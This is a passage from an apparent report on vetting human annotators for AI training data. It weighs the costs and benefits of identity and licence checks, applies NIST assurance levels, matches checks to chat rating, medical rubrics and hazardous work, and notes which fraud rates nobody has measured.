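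It could then have a specialist call everyone it flagged. A 15-minute call costs about $90, at $250 an hour for the specialist and $111 an hour for the annotator. The 90 or so calls would cost about $8,200, compared with $84,000 for calling all 927 accounts. Calling only the flagged accounts would miss the 15 owners who rented out their accounts but answered every face check.

### When another check is worth adding

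A check is worth adding when the harm it prevents exceeds its fee, the value of the honest workers it drives away and the expected cost of holding their data. Per applicant, this means:

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × r × V + b × L

Here p is the share of impostors among the people who reach the check, d is the share of those impostors it stops, and H is the harm one impostor would do. The fee is c, r is the share of honest people the check turns away, and V is the value of each honest person turned away. The chance that an applicant's data leaks is b, and L is the cost of that leak.

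To continue the example, suppose a check costs $1.50, replacing an honest expert costs $500, and there is a 1% chance of a leak that costs $200 per person. The total cost per applicant is $17.75:

- $1.50 for the fee
- $14.25 for lost honest workers
- $2 for the risk of a leak

Five percent of applicants are impostors and the check stops 90% of them, so it pays for itself if each one would do at least $394 of harm. That is about three and a half hours' pay at $111 an hour, so the check is worthwhile if an impostor would otherwise submit half a day of work that the developer has to throw away. The fee is only 8% of the cost, so it is one of the least important numbers for a buyer comparing vendors.

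A second check of the same quality is much harder to justify. After the first check, only 0.5% of the remaining people are impostors, so to be worth its price the second has to prevent about $3,800 of harm per impostor, or 34 hours of wasted work. Even that figure assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. A forged card that passed one document check may well pass another, so the second check should usually test for something different, such as a missing licence.

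The result also depends on whose losses count. If a refused expert would otherwise have earned $8,880 for 80 hours of work, counting it all as the loss raises the threshold for the first check from $394 to about $5,700. That threshold is probably too high, because she may find other work and another qualified person may take her place. But a buyer who counts only its own recruiting costs will accept checks that are too harsh on honest applicants.

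### Choosing a level by the harm an impostor could do

Buyers who can't put a dollar value on harm can use a rougher method. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management*, written for federal agencies, describes five steps:

1. Define the service, the groups who use it and the people it could affect.
2. Estimate the harm if an impostor got in as a member of each group.
3. Choose an initial assurance level for each group. Low harm leads to IAL1, moderate to IAL2 and high to IAL3.
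4. Adjust the level or the controls after considering privacy, legitimate users who would give up, and current threats.
5. Measure the results and keep improving the system.

In the second step, NIST requires organisations to consider at least the effects on their mission, reputation, access to information, finances, and human or environmental safety. It lets them skip identity proofing if a service needs no personal information, or if accepting whatever users enter would cause insignificant harm.

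Organisations can choose how to combine the ratings, and their choice can change the starting level. Suppose a vendor rates a job as low harm in four categories and high in safety. If it uses the highest rating, it starts at IAL3. If it scores the ratings from 1 to 3 and averages them, it gets 1.4, which rounds to low, so it starts at IAL1. NIST accepts either method if the organisation documents it and uses it consistently. For work that could injure someone, using the highest rating is safer, because low financial risk doesn't compensate for a dangerous medical answer.

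NIST describes a typical IAL1 user as someone who can't commit fraud directly through the service or receive payments until an offline or manual step is complete, and a typical IAL2 user as someone who can commit financial fraud or see proprietary information. Many annotators fit the IAL2 description, because they can claim false hours and see a developer's unreleased material. Yet Mercor's published process collects only enough evidence for IAL1. Stripe's separate payment check may reduce the risk of fraud, but it doesn't protect the developer's unreleased material.

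The method doesn't cover annotators' qualifications. It also mainly concerns people who get in without permission, but an annotator who rents out her account gives the substitute permission. A vendor should treat false qualifications and account rental as separate risks and add its own controls for them, which NIST allows.

Under NIST's method, agencies that change a level or a basic control to save money must document the decision, although cost is not a formal input. A developer could ask its vendor for the same kind of record to learn whether the vendor dropped a check because it shut out too many people or because it was expensive.

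### Matching the checks to three jobs

The table applies this reasoning to three kinds of work. The ratings are judgements, not official NIST classifications.

| | Rating everyday chat answers | Writing medical rubrics | Hazardous biology or security work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main harm | One person casts several votes | A model learns dangerous advice | Dangerous information reaches the wrong person |
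| Harm rating | Low | Moderate, or high without review | High |
| Identity | None or IAL1 | IAL2, or IAL3 without review | IAL3 |
| Qualification | Short practice test | Licence, matched by name and date of birth | Degree, employer and references |
| During work | Hidden questions and a search for shared bank accounts | Face checks and random calls from a specialist | Supervised work on the developer's own equipment |

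For everyday ratings, a vendor may need no identity check beyond the one its payment company already performs. A $12 licence check would add nothing, and a criminal search would cost as much as a low-paid rater earns in several hours. Finding duplicate accounts matters more. The vendor would need stricter checks if raters saw an unreleased model.

For medical rubrics, a $4 IAL2 check, a $12 licence check and a $125 half-hour with a specialist would cost $141 in total, less than the $180 an hour that Outlier advertises to American physicians. If two other doctors review every rubric, one impostor can do less damage, so a moderate rating is reasonable. If nobody reviews the rubrics, a mistaken one could reward lethal advice, so the vendor should start from a high rating.

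Hazardous work differs because the annotator can do harm without submitting anything. Someone who tests whether a model will help design a pathogen may see answers that the public can't. Proving her name and doctorate doesn't show that she can be trusted with those answers. A vendor also has to consider her motives and connections, which is closer to a security clearance than an identity check.

Government background investigations give some idea of how much money and time vetting can take. DCSA, which investigates people for sensitive US government work, charges $197 for its most basic investigation in the 2027 fiscal year. *What a Cleared Hire Really Costs*, on a recruitment site for people with clearances, puts a Tier 5 investigation, the kind required for Top Secret access, at $5,890, or 53 hours' pay at Mercor's average hourly rate. The fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations took 57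 days on average in early 2026, so a project lasting a few weeks could end before anyone was cleared.

A data vendor can't buy such an investigation, since the government runs them for its own purposes. But judging by the figures, developers should probably keep a small, long-term group for hazardous work rather than recruit strangers for each project. They can also divide the work so that no annotator sees a complete dangerous procedure. No developer appears to have published how it vets annotators for this work, so it's unclear whether any already do this.

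### The numbers nobody has measured

List prices are the easiest part of these calculations to find. No vendor has published reliable figures for the share of impostors among its applicants, how many of them pass the checks, how many account holders rent out their accounts, or how much harm a bad account does to a model. Nobody has measured the value of the honest experts the checks exclude, and any estimate of the chance of a breach is a guess.

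Vendors can easily report their pass rate, but it doesn't fill these gaps. In the example, 92.7% of applicants pass. A vendor with no impostors among its applicants would report the same rate if its check wrongly refused 7.3% of them.

But a rough estimate can be enough to decide what to address first. In the original example, halving renting removes more bad accounts than halving false acceptance if more than about 0.54% of honest holders rent out their accounts. For about $9,000, specialists could call 100 randomly chosen annotators and ask about their recent work. Finding even two or three substitutes would suggest that renting deserves attention first. If the calls reliably exposed substitutes and found none, the true rate would probably be below 3%, but it could still be above or below 0.54%. Showing that it was below 0.54% would take about 550 calls with no substitutes found and cost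 about $50,000.
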